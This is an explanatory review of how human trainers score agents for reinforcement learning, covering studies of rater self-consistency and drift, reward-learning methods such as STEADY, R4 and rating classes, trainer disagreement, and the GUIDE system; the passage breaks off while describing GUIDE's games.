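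In a demonstration by Arakawa and colleagues, a camera filmed a human trainer's face while a small robot car drove through a physical maze, and a neural network classified the trainer's expression. Happiness counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. About 15% of the scores had the wrong sign, but the car still learned to find its way. There was no error-free run for comparison, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the errors affected learning.

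If the errors are random, a 15% error rate does little damage. A move that deserves +1 averages 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and one that deserves −1 averages −0.7, so their order is unchanged. The damage would be greater if the camera system classified a trainer's look of concentration as anger, because the errors would then cluster on difficult moves.

The simulated trainer leaves out most of what makes people hard to learn from. Its standard never changes, and its scores don't depend on the agent's earlier behavior. It withholds feedback at random, whereas most of the trainers in Loftin and colleagues' studies withheld it for a reason. It wrongly punishes necessary detours because it measures the distance to the goal as if there were no walls, but this error stays the same throughout training.

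Human trainers can also do better than a simulated one. Cederborg and colleagues wrote a simulated trainer for Pac-Man that was based on one winning strategy and punished any departure from it, including moves that would also have won. Agents trained with its judgements averaged 444 points on one board and 372 on another. Agents trained with the judgements of the 26 people, who accepted more than one way of winning, averaged 462 and 413.

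## Ninety people scoring the same robot clips twice

Designers choose how often simulated trainers contradict themselves. To measure how often real people do, Yu and colleagues had ninety people score the same robot clips twice.

### One recording, shown twice

A humanoid robot had to move its gripper to a green button and press it. Each action moved the gripper four or five centimetres left, right, forward, backward or down. Yu and colleagues recorded a half-trained robot making six attempts, three of which succeeded, and cut the recording into 100 three-second clips, each showing one action. Ninety workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored the clips in order. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half picked a whole number from 0 to 10. The workers then scored the same 100 clips again, without being told that they were repeats. Three robotics researchers who tried the scoring task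 beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

Unlike a learning agent, this robot did exactly the same things in both halves, and every clip except the first came after the same clip both times. Any difference between a clip's two scores therefore came from the person. People may have scored differently in the second half because they were more practised and more bored by then, or because they had already watched the robot fail three times and expected something different of it.

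### How often people agreed with themselves

People who clicked "good" or "bad" gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of clips, on average. People who used the 0-to-10 scale repeated their exact number for only 25.2%. But changing a score from 6 to 7 is a much smaller contradiction than changing "good" to "bad", so Yu and colleagues also calculated agreement counting scores up to two points apart as the same. By that measure, the 0-to-10 group reached 77.7%, and the two groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.775).

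A wider tolerance also makes chance agreement more likely. The table shows the measured figures beside the agreement expected if scores were picked at random, with each number equally likely, either from the whole scale or from five neighbouring numbers, such as 4 to 8.

| Scale and tolerance | Measured | Random, whole scale | Random, five neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad | 76.3% | 50% | – |
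| 0 to 10, exact | 25.2% | 9% | 20% |
| 0 to 10, within one | 58.2% | 26% | 52% |
| 0 to 10, within two | 77.7% | 40% | 76% |

Both groups were far more consistent than someone picking at random from the whole scale. But the last column shows that a person who clicked random numbers between 4 and 8 without looking at the robot would have been nearly as consistent as the average participant. The same is true of good/bad scoring, where someone who clicks "good" 86% of the time without looking would agree with themselves about 76% of the time.

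The participants weren't clicking at random, since robots trained on their scores learned something, as described below. Agreement percentages alone can't show this. They also can't settle which scale is more consistent, because the answer depends on the tolerance, and nothing in the data justifies choosing two points. With a tolerance of one point, the good/bad scale still had clearly higher agreement (p < 0.0001).

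If the differences between first and second scores followed a bell curve, the figures would imply a standard deviation of roughly 2 points for the differences and about 1.4 points for the error in each score. For two moves that a trainer would score 4 and 6 on average, a single score for each would then put them in the wrong order about one time in six.

Chance-corrected figures for self-agreement exist for a different task, judging machine translations. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 students rate translations from 1 to 5 and another 14 choose the better of two. Some translations came up twice, and the researchers measured each rater's consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Self-agreement averaged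 0.40 on the five-point scale and 0.51 for comparisons. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.16), though with so few raters a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

People whose scores are used to train language models also often contradict themselves. For *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched a public dataset for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user typed "Hello" and the model offered to help.

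Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such a person has no opinion to measure and answers only because the form requires it. Something similar may happen when people score robots. A sideways move early in an attempt may seem neither good nor bad to the trainer, but the page won't advance until they click. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small set of items in every dataset, because the problem can't be observed directly without repeats.

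### Most people's averages moved

Random errors in individual scores should largely cancel over 100 clips. If the error is about 2 points per pair of scores, a person's average over 100 clips should change by only about 0.2 between the two halves, and about one person in 80 should see a change of more than 0.5. On the 0-to-10 scale, the average changed by more than 0.5 for 41 of the 45 people.

For good/bad scores, the cut-off was a change of more than five percentage points in the share of "good" answers, and 33 of 45 people passed it. Luck explains more of these cases, because with a quarter of answers flipping at random, roughly a quarter of people would pass the cut-off anyway. These 33 and the people who passed the other cut-off make up the 74 of 90 people that Yu and colleagues report as having shifted.

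Of the ninety people, 48 became more generous and 26 became stricter. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers get stricter as the agent improves. This robot didn't improve, so the experiment can't test their suspicion, but it shows that standards can change even when the agent's behavior doesn't. Yu and colleagues suggest that people expected the robot to do well at such an easy task. That might explain why generosity was more common, but not why 26 people became stricter. A correction that assumes everyone gets stricter would have made the scores less consistent for most of these people.

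Yu and colleagues also tested each person separately and found that 15 of the 45 good/bad scorers and 27 of the 45 number scorers gave significantly different scores in the two halves. Their test compared each person's two sets of 100 scores as wholes, without matching each clip to its repeat. It would therefore miss someone who gave equal numbers of "good" and "bad" scores in the first half and then reversed every score in the second. The number of people who changed their scoring is probably higher than these counts.

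Good/bad scoring does not record some of the drift, so 15 against 27 does not show that it suffers less from drift. If a trainer becomes one point more generous, a clip that was worth 8 is now worth 9, but on a two-button page it is "good" both times. Only clips near the border between good and bad change label. This protects the reward model from small shifts, but each clip that does change goes from approval to disapproval or the reverse, which is the largest error a two-button trainer can make.

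### The same robot, different scorers

Scores differed even more between people than between one person's two scorings of the same clips. Yu and colleagues compared every pair of people who had used the same scale. On average, each person using the good/bad scale differed significantly from 58% of the others, and each person using the number scale from 84%. Everyone had watched identical clips, so the differences came from the people, who may weigh mistakes differently or prefer different parts of the scale.

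A rater's preference for one part of the scale is fairly easy to remove. Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted each rater's average from their ratings and divided by that rater's standard deviation. Agreement between raters rose from 0.23 to 0.28, slightly above the 0.24 for comparisons. The improvement was small, so most of the disagreement didn't come from raters' habits in using the scale.

### Does a finer scale tell the agent more?

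Yu and colleagues tested whether the extra numbers on a 0-to-10 scale carry information by correlating each person's scores with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate: the advantage (for COACH), the action's Q value divided by the sum of the Q values of all actions in that state (for TAMER), and the action's rank among the five available (for policy shaping, a method that treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action was right). The correlations did not differ significantly between the two scales for any of these quantities, with p-values of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.75.

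The p-value of 0.97 gives no evidence that the groups differ, but it doesn't show that the two scales are equally good. With 45 people in each group, a test of this kind would miss a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time.

Yu and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which doesn't obviously favour either scale but treats them differently. It depends only on the order of the values, so it ignores how far apart the scores are, which is much of what a finer scale is supposed to add. It also has a lower maximum for good/bad scores. A flawless trainer who calls the better half of all moves "good" and the rest "bad" reaches a correlation of about 0.87 with a target that has no ties, while a flawless trainer with eleven numbers can get close to 1. If the two groups had equal correlations, the number scorers may have fallen further short of what their scale allowed.

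It also does not test MacGlashan and colleagues' theory that scores follow the advantage, because the theory concerns the policy the trainer is watching, while Yu and colleagues were interested in the values under a fully trained policy.

The finer scale did at least cost nothing in time. Both groups took between 29 and 30 minutes, including the instructions.

### STEADY: finding each person's border between good and bad

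How TAMER uses a score depends on whether it is praise or criticism, and a 6 out of 10 could be either. Yu and colleagues left negative numbers off the scale because a marked zero would have led people to sort their scores into praise and criticism themselves. They then wrote a filter called STEADY ("Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics") that estimates the border between the two from the scores alone. It assumes that each trainer's scores form two overlapping groups, one for behaviour they like and one for behaviour they don't.

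1. STEADY collects the first 20 scores. Those above their average go into a positive pile and the rest into a negative pile.
2. For each new score, it tries both piles and keeps the choice that leaves the piles further apart. It measures this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the scores in one pile would have to move to match the other. When the piles don't overlap, this is just the difference between their averages.
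3. It gives the score a weight that depends on its position in its pile.
4. If the score lies within three standard deviations of both piles, STEADY moves the lowest positive score to the negative pile and the highest negative score to the positive one, to pull apart piles that have become mixed.
5. TAMER receives the weight with a plus or minus sign instead of the original score.

Suppose one trainer's positive pile holds 7, 8 and 9 and the negative pile holds 2, 3 and 4. Adding a new 7 to the positive pile would make the averages 7.75 and 3, which are 4.75 apart. Adding it to the negative pile would make them 8 and 4, which are only 4 apart, so the 7 counts as praise. A more generous trainer has 9, 9 and 10 in the positive pile and 6, 7 and 7 in the negative pile. Here the averages would be about 2.1 apart with the new 7 in the positive pile and about 2.6 apart with it in the negative pile,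 so this trainer's 7 counts as criticism.

The weight depends on two shares of the pile that the score belongs to. A is the share of that pile lying between the averages of the two piles, and B is the share lying between the pile's own average and the new score. On the far side of the average, away from the other pile, the weight is 1 + A + B. On the near side it is 1 − A + B. If the piles are well separated, A is about 0.5, so an emphatic score can weigh nearly 2 and a lukewarm one between 0.5 and 1. (As printed, the second formula gives a lukewarm score *more* weight the closer it gets to the other pile, which is the opposite of what one would want and may be a misprint.)

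Because the weights are calculated from proportions of the scores, equal steps on the scale can change them by different amounts. If a trainer gives many 7s and 8s but rarely 9s or 10s, going from 7 to 8 can change the weight a lot, while going from 9 to 10 changes it very little.

### What the filter gained

Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's scores and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. They measured success by the environment reward, which could range from −50 to 14. The 45 people who used the 0-to-10 scale supplied the scores for STEADY and three simpler treatments.

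| Scores used for training | Average return compared with STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good/bad | 4.22 lower |
| 0 to 10, cut into good and bad at 5 | 4.99 lower |
| 0 to 10, with 5 subtracted | 5.12 lower |
| 0 to 10, compared with the average of the last 20 scores | 6.07 lower |

All four differences are statistically significant (p < 0.0003). Based on the table, raw numbers did about 0.9 worse than plain good/bad. The extra detail in the numbers helped only after STEADY had processed it.

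The evidence that STEADY beats other ways of handling the same scores is stronger than the evidence that numeric scores beat good/bad buttons. The first comparison uses the same 45 people throughout. In the second, the good/bad agents learned from a different 45 people, who may have been better or worse trainers for reasons unrelated to the scale.

The sliding window did worst, although Yu and colleagues had tried window sizes from 1 to 200 before settling on 20. It judges each score only against recent ones, which should help when a trainer's standards drift, but it adjusts in the same way when the robot's behaviour improves. If the robot has just earned twenty 9s, an accurate 8 for a decent move falls below the average and counts as a punishment. STEADY avoids this by keeping all the old scores, so its border moves slowly. For the same reason, if a trainer's standard changes halfway through,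 many scores will fall on the wrong side of the border before it has moved far enough.

Yu and colleagues developed STEADY with the same scores they tested it on, so its advantage might shrink with new trainers. They also didn't test the signs and the weights separately, so most of the gain may have come from finding the right border or from the weights.

The task was also easy. The robot had about 3,500 combinations of state and action, and the clips showed at most 100 of them. The page waited for an answer after each clip, so there was no delay to correct for and no new behaviour to watch while deciding. Live trainers have a harder job, so they are probably no more consistent. People saw each clip only twice, about 15 minutes apart, so the experiment can't show whether their standards keep changing over a longer session or eventually settle.

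### Giving the scale fixed ends

Another way to get more consistent scores is to ask a question with a clearer answer. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) had 18 people score a tea-making robot from 0 to 100 in the usual way and another 18 estimate what percentage of the task was complete. Everyone knows what 0% and 100% complete mean, whereas a quality score of 0 or 100 is open to interpretation.

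The estimates of progress varied less from person to person in all four recordings that contained a mistake. The difference was significant in two of them and just short of significance in the other two (p = 0.058 and 0.060). In another test, with three simpler tasks, estimating progress took no more time or effort than scoring.

But progress measures something different from the ordinary score, and is sometimes a worse measure. When the robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, final progress was 89, almost the same as the 91.5 for a perfect run, while the ordinary score fell from 95 to 63. An agent trained on progress alone would be penalized little for dropping the cup. In the recording where the robot lost the cup at the start, the ordinary score was misleading. It ended at 91 because the later motions looked fine, while progress ended at 23. The experiment also measured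 only agreement between people, so it doesn't show whether someone would give the same percentage twice.

### Keeping only the class

If the distances between scores are unreliable, a reward model doesn't have to use them. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people sorted short recordings into classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good". The model predicts a reward for each step and sums them, with discounting, to get a total for the recording. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

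The borders between classes come from the person's own habits. Suppose someone rates ten recordings and calls two bad, five ok and three good. The program sorts the ten by predicted total and puts the first border between the second and third, and the next between the seventh and eighth. A harsher person who calls six of them bad gets a different border, and "ok" can cover a wide or a narrow range of totals. The probability that the person puts a recording with total R into the class between borders B₁ and B₂ is proportional to

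exp( −k (R − B₁)(R − B₂) )

where a larger k means a more reliable rater. The expression is largest when R is halfway between the borders. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the classes that the person actually chose as probable as possible.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that this ignores the order of the classes, because it penalises a wrong class regardless of how far off it is, and adds a version based on regression. The objection seems overstated. All the classes lie along one line of predicted totals, so the model gives a "good" recording a much lower probability of being "good" if its predicted total is deep in the "bad" range than if it is in the neighbouring "ok" range. The method does lose differences within a class, since it pulls all the "good" recordings towards the same middle value.

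To find the best number of rating classes, one of the researchers trained a simulated running robot with two to eight. Three to seven worked better than two or eight, but with one expert and three runs per setting, this is a hint at most. The 20 people in the main user study used only two classes. They gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 when choosing between two recordings, and the agents trained on their ratings did about as well or better. White and colleagues acknowledge that raters may become inconsistent as they tire, and leave measuring this to future work.

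### Keeping only the order

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduced a method called R4, which needs no borders at all. It draws one recording from each class, ranks them by predicted total, and compares the ranks with the classes. If three recordings belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is

[ (0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)² ] / 3 = 2/3

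and it falls to 0 once the order is right. (Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives the training algorithm no direction to follow, so R4 uses a smoothed version.) It makes no difference whether the trainer called the three recordings 2, 6 and 7 or 1, 9 and 10. R4 also never compares two recordings from the same class, so the model is free to see differences between them that the trainer didn't mark.

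In the R4 user study, eight people rated recordings of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target and a one-legged hopper. They could use as many rating classes as they liked, add a new one below the lowest if they saw a worse recording, and skip recordings they weren't sure about. They ended up using between four and 12 classes. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings per person, once with R4 and once with White and colleagues' method. The hopper's average return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method, and the arm's was −27.7 against −44.6 (p < 0.006 for both).

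The study is small, with six or seven people per task, most of whom worked in computing, but the gains are large. The sampling has a weakness, because some people put a single recording in a class of its own. R4 draws one recording from every class each time, so that one rating takes part in every comparison. If that rating is a mistake, it counts far more than one rating in a hundred.

The study also compared R4 only with another method that discards distances, so it doesn't show that discarding them is better than using them. The translation experiment suggests the opposite. Kreutzer and colleagues fitted one reward model to the standardised ratings by regression and another to the comparisons. The regression model's predictions correlated better with an independent measure of translation errors (0.22 against 0.13, ignoring the sign), and it improved the translation system more. The ratings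 apparently contained useful information beyond their order, at least after they were standardised and averaged over 16 raters. A live session usually has only one trainer, so its scores can't be averaged across raters.

### Between order and distance

Some methods keep part of the distance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), on graded comparisons of language-model answers, learns from the data how large a difference in reward separates one grade from the next. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* turns 0-to-10 scores into comparisons, and makes each comparison less certain when the scores are close. For two recordings whose scores differ by Δ, the probability that the higher-scored one is better is set to

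1 − 1 / (2(Δ + 2)²)

which gives 99% for a difference of five points and 94% for a difference of one.

The 94% figure looks too high, given that people who scored the same robot clip twice changed their score three times out of four. The method's robustness tests added random errors with a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points, below the roughly 1.4 points estimated from the repeated clips. However, the method's human users could see earlier recordings with their scores, which probably made them more consistent than people judging clips one at a time.

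A ranking also doesn't determine where zero is. Adding 1 to the reward of every step changes no ranking among recordings of equal length, so R4 can't distinguish the two versions. This is harmless for the reaching arm, whose attempts all last 50 steps, but not for tasks that end at a goal, such as Knox and Stone's episodic maze.

None of these methods removes drift. The R4 paper shows that when ratings are noisy, the best predicted rank for a recording is the average of the ratings it would get. R4 therefore recovers the right order as long as better recordings get higher ratings on average, even if individual ratings are erratic. If raters' standards drift, better recordings may not get higher ratings on average.

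## Thirty-six people scoring the same robot mistakes

Yu and colleagues' participants disagreed with each other even more than with themselves, but we can't tell from their scores what each person was looking for. This is easier to see in the task Georgiou and colleagues chose. Thirty-six people watched a robot play the card game Set and scored each of its attempts from 1 to 10. They all saw the same mistakes and got no instructions on how to score them.

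### Two ways to be partly right

Each Set card has four features (number, shape, colour and fill), each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on each. The robot had to find the only set on a board of 12 cards, from which there are 220 ways to choose three.

A wrong choice can be partly right by being close to the answer on this board or close to obeying the rules of the game. Let c be the number of chosen cards that belong to the solution, which measures the first, and f the number of features on which the chosen cards satisfy the rule, which measures the second. If the robot picks two cards from the solution and a third that breaks the rule on shape, colour and fill, then c = 2 and f = 1. If it picks no cards from the solution but satisfies the rule on three features, then c = 0 and f = 3.

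For each board, the participant had a minute to look for the set and then saw the solution. The robot pointed at three cards with its arm, a ring or a buzzer signaled the result, and the participant typed a score. The robot kept trying until it was right. Georgiou and colleagues had scripted all 34 attempts across the eight boards, and 26 of them were wrong. Across the wrong attempts, c and f are almost uncorrelated (correlation about 0.09), so the scores can show which of the two a person rewards.

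### What people gave credit for

Correct answers scored 9.87 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Mistakes averaged 4.20, with a standard deviation of 2.36. Everyone gave partial credit, scoring some mistakes higher than others.

Georgiou and colleagues then fitted a regression to each person's scores:

score = a + β₁c + β₂f

The weights β₁ and β₂ show how many points a person gave for each extra solution card and each extra satisfied rule. The formula explained an average of 84% of the variance in a person's scores, with a range of 61% to 98%. Seven people gave significant weight only to the rules, nine only to the cards, and 20 to both. In interviews afterwards, participants described their scoring in ways that matched these results.

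The 84% makes the formula look a little better than it is, because the regressions appear to include the correct answers, and the difference between right and wrong answers alone accounts for about 57% of the variance in the pooled scores. A weight that isn't significant may be small rather than zero, so some of the 16 people with one significant weight probably cared somewhat about the other factor. Since the robot usually got better from one attempt to the next, some of the points that the formula assigns to c or f may have been praise for improvement.

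Participants don't seem to have been more lenient with the robot because they struggled with the game themselves. They failed to find the set on 173 of 288 boards, but the correlation between how hard they found a board and how they scored the robot on it was only 0.01.

### Consistent trainers can look noisy together

Suppose one trainer gives a score of 1 + 3c and another gives 2 + 2f. Both give 10 for a correct answer, and neither ever changes a score.

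| Mistake | First trainer | Second trainer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two solution cards, no rules satisfied | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| No solution cards, three rules satisfied | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |

The first trainer scores the first mistake six points higher than the second, and the second trainer does the reverse. A reward model fitted by regression to both trainers' scores predicts 4.5 for each mistake, so it follows neither trainer's strategy. Someone who saw only the pooled scores would see the same mistake scored 7 once and 2 another time, and might conclude that people score carelessly.

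In the Set data, a typical person's scores differed from the predictions of that person's own formula by roughly 1.3 points. This estimate is the standard deviation of all the scores, 3.18, times the square root of the unexplained 16%. The 2.36-point spread among mistakes is wider because it also includes real differences between the mistakes and differences in how people weighed them.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the model, such as the trainer's identity. They prove that regression converges to the average over the hidden context, which in practice favours whoever gives the most scores. If the first trainer supplied three quarters of the scores in the example, the averages would be 5.75 and 2.75, and the model's ranking would match the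 first trainer's.

Showing people the same clip twice, as Yu and colleagues did, can't detect this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about people who rate how "helpful" a chatbot's answer is. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can repeat their own ratings perfectly, even though the two are measuring different things.

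One response, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to predict a range of scores instead of a single number. This would show that the scores for both mistakes in the example vary widely. But a wide range can come from two consistent people who disagree or from one erratic person, and the model can't distinguish these cases without data on who gave each score.

If the program has a record of which trainer gave each score, it can estimate each trainer's habits separately. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) estimates how each trainer uses silence, and a program for Set could estimate β₁ and β₂ for each person in the same way.

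### The same goal, taught with different success

Using a single trainer avoids disagreement between people, but the agent then depends entirely on that person's strategy. Simulations by Georgiou and colleagues suggest that some strategies teach much better than others.

Each person's formula served as a simulated trainer, which scored random choices on 10 million boards of eight cards. For each simulated trainer, a neural network learned to predict the scores from the cards alone, without being given c or f. The network then played 1,000 new boards by picking the three cards with the highest predicted score.

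On average, the networks found the set on 62.9% of the new boards. The best reached 100% and the worst 3.2%, barely better than guessing, which succeeds once in 56 tries. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, so large that most networks must have either nearly mastered the game or hardly learned it.

This is surprising, because almost any of these strategies would be good enough if the network learned it perfectly. Only the correct answer has c = 3 and f = 4, so any formula that rewards one factor and doesn't penalise the other ranks it first. The difference must come from how easily the network can learn the scores. This may be because f depends only on the three chosen cards, while c depends on where the set is, which is what the network is trying to learn. The simulations didn't test this explanation.

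Real people gave far more for a correct answer than for a near miss, and the simulated trainers can't reproduce that jump because their formulas are straight lines. Suppose someone gives 2, 3 and 4 for mistakes with zero, one and two solution cards, and 10 for a correct answer. A line fitted to c alone over the 34 attempts would predict about 6.0 for two cards and 8.4 for the correct answer, which shrinks the gap from 6 points to 2.3. Some of the failures may therefore come from the formulas and not from the people whose scores they were fitted to. In other respects the simulated trainers were better than real ones, since no real trainer gives 10 million scores without a mistake.

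People who knew machine learning well or fairly well did not have significantly better strategies than the others (p = 0.13). Familiarity with artificial intelligence in general (p = 0.25) and earlier experience with Set (p = 0.27) made no significant difference either. With only 12 people in one group and 24 in the other, the first test could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it agrees with the results of Knox and Stone's Mountain Car experiment. (Zhang and colleagues looked for the difference in cognitive tests instead.)

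### Teaching people to score

If some strategies work better than others, we can try to teach them. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, had 20 novices score the movements of a small robot arm that was supposed to reach a target point. They saw one position and one movement at a time and scored the movement with a slider. They gave only eight scores per test, the minimum needed to fit the eight unknown weights in the robot's estimate of action values. With so few scores, averaging could not reduce a trainer's errors.

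Sun and colleagues had chosen a task with a known ideal score:

ideal score = −0.01 × (distance to target² + length of movement²)

with both lengths in millimetres. During practice, half the novices saw a second bar on the slider marking the ideal score. They learned one part of the formula at a time, starting with the fact that positions equally far from the target deserve equal scores for movements of the same size. The other half practised on the same examples without the second bar.

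Most people wouldn't give the ideal scores. If the arm is 60 mm from the target and jumps straight onto it, the score is −0.01 × (3,600 + 3,600) = −72. If it moves 10 mm in the wrong direction, it gets a much better score, −37. The formula penalises large movements because they could damage the robot. It leaves out direction because the learning algorithm adds up future scores itself, so praise for direction would count the same progress twice. TAMER needs its trainers to do the opposite and take direction into account, so a person trained for one algorithm could be a bad trainer for the other.

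After practice with the ideal scores, the novices' scoring error fell by 83%, and the robot's deviation from the ideal path fell by 89% (p = 0.013). The group without the second bar didn't improve significantly. Sun and colleagues also tested a second skill that the novices hadn't practised, reaching a line instead of a point. The scoring error on this skill fell by 64%. The robot's path error fell by 70%, but this wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the claim that training improved the robot's performance on new skills is weaker than the claim that it improved the scores. Sun and colleagues suggest that different movements can earn the same total reward on the line task, which makes path error a poor measure of teaching there.

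Another approach is to tell trainers what they misunderstand about the robot. Vollmer (2025) describes an experiment in which 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game. A language model analysed what the teachers said they intended, and feedback based on this analysis worked significantly better than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

### Leading people to judge as the method assumes

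Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues applied the same idea to comparisons of recorded behaviour in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants learned how a delivery game is scored, then judged pairs of short clips that usually showed a vehicle making three moves. The vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin, and earns 50 for reaching the destination.

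Suppose in one clip the vehicle collects three coins while driving away from the destination, for a total of 0. In the other, it drives three squares towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. A person who compares the clips' total points prefers the first, while a person who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second, because it brings the vehicle closer to the 50 points. Some learning methods assume that people compare total points, and others assume that they judge decisions by the advantage of each action under the best possible policy.

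The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in three ways. They showed the relevant numbers beside the clips, trained people to calculate and use them, or only changed the question. In another experiment, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different points. The table gives the share of judgements that matched the intended rule.

| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Control | Changed |
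|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | points earned | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | quality of decisions | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | points earned | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | quality of decisions | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | points earned | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | quality of decisions | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
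| Wording of the question | points earned | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording of the question | quality of decisions | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the increases in the table are statistically significant, but the p-values overstate how certain the results are, because the tests count every judgement separately even though most groups had only nine or ten people. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game or judged carelessly. In the first training experiment, this removed nine people each from the control and points groups but only one from the decisions group, so the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

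The decisions rule probably failed to carry over to the new game because it takes more effort. People who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points.

Better agreement with a rule didn't always produce a better reward model. Training people in the decisions rule led to near-perfect driving more often, but training them to count points in the same game did not, even though it made their judgements fit the rule much better. Like R4, a model that learns from points earned can't determine where zero is unless some pairs contain a clip that ends early, and the data had too few such pairs. Adding 50 artificial ones improved the results.

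### What training may change

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they don't try to alter what people value, only how people turn those values into judgements. One objection is that the two changes are hard to tell apart. A trained person may be expressing the same opinion more clearly, or may be applying the researchers' rule instead.

The study's own survey gives some reason to worry. Trained participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The decisions group averaged 6.3, but the points group only 4.2, close to the middle of the scale. The points group also answered a different question from the control group. They used arithmetic to find the path with "the highest score so far", while the control group chose the path they preferred.

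Whether this matters depends on why the designers want human judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who judge a system's behaviour. They can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to check. They can supply independent evidence, for example about what is harmful or what a community finds offensive. Or they can have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

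Training scorers works well when the designers already know what they want. The robot arm's designers did, so a novice who scored differently was wrong. Teaching everyone to score Set by how many rules were satisfied would also be harmless, since all 36 people wanted the robot to find the set and differed only in how they gave partial credit. But suppose two people score a robot that folds laundry, and one cares about speed while the other cares about neatness. Teaching both to score speed would make their scores agree, but the data would no longer show that one of them prefers neatness. If the designers were collecting scores to learn what people like, or to let people decide, they would lose the information they wanted.

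Repeating clips and measuring agreement wouldn't reveal the loss, because trained people tend to agree with themselves and with each other. The influence can also be hard for outsiders to see. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) studied OpenAI's public documents on training with human feedback and concluded that normative constraints are so deeply embedded in these systems that they are hard to scrutinise.

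The objection is weaker if untrained people don't already have a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues review evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that equivalent wordings can produce different choices. In the delivery game, changing only the question raised agreement with the points rule by ten percentage points. Untrained people may therefore still give distorted answers, because the question and the screen influence them.

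Designers can reduce the risk by collecting some scores before training people, to see what changed, and by asking people whether they agree with the rule. They can also choose a learning method that requires less training. In the delivery game, the control group in the training experiment already followed the decisions rule in 68.8% of judgements, compared with 53.7% for the points rule, so people would have to change less if the method were built on the decisions rule.

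## GUIDE: a reward model that replaces the trainer after ten minutes

Unlike Sun and colleagues, who taught novices how to score, Zhang and colleagues gave the trainers for GUIDE almost no guidance. They recruited 50 adults who had no experience with the tasks or the algorithm, paid them $20 a session, and asked them only to judge how well the agent was doing. After ten minutes, a neural network took over the scoring and the agent went on training.

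### From mouse position to reward

The trainer scores every step by hovering the mouse over a scale from −1 to 1. The recordings, which Ji and Chen later reanalysed, contain two scores per second, so ten minutes of hovering produces about 1,200.

At each step, the program does four things:

1. It assigns the current score to the step that the agent took a fixed time earlier. In the mazes this delay is one second, or about two steps.
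2. It adds the score f to the environment reward: r = r_env + f.
3. It trains the agent on this sum with DDPG, a standard algorithm for tasks in which an action is a set of continuous numbers, such as a point on a map. One network estimates action values, and another learns to output the action with the highest estimate.
4. It adjusts a separate network, Ĥ, which predicts the score from the images and the agent's action, to make the squared error (f − Ĥ(s, a))² smaller.

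When the trainer leaves, Ĥ(s, a) replaces f in the sum.

Suppose an agent in a maze moves into an unexplored corridor and the trainer holds the mouse at +0.6. The task subtracts 1 per step, so the total reward is −0.4. If the agent instead turns back to where it started and the trainer gives −0.5, the total is −1.5. Without the trainer's scores, both steps earn −1, so an agent that has never found the treasure can learn which step was better only from those scores.

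Zhang and colleagues argue that hovering is less distracting than choosing a key, and that a continuous scale carries more information. To support the second claim, they show how often one person gave each score when using each interface on the same task. This is weak evidence, because aimless hovering also produces many different values.

### Three games

| Game | What the agent chooses | Environment reward | When it ends |
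|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | where to release the ball, when to start steering it, and in which direction | pins knocked down | after ten rolls |
| Find Treasure | the next place to go in a partly explored maze | −1 per step, +10 for the treasure | at the treasure or after 15 seconds |
| Hide and Seek | the next place to go while chasing a hider | −1 per step, +10 for catching the hider | at the catch or after 15 seconds |

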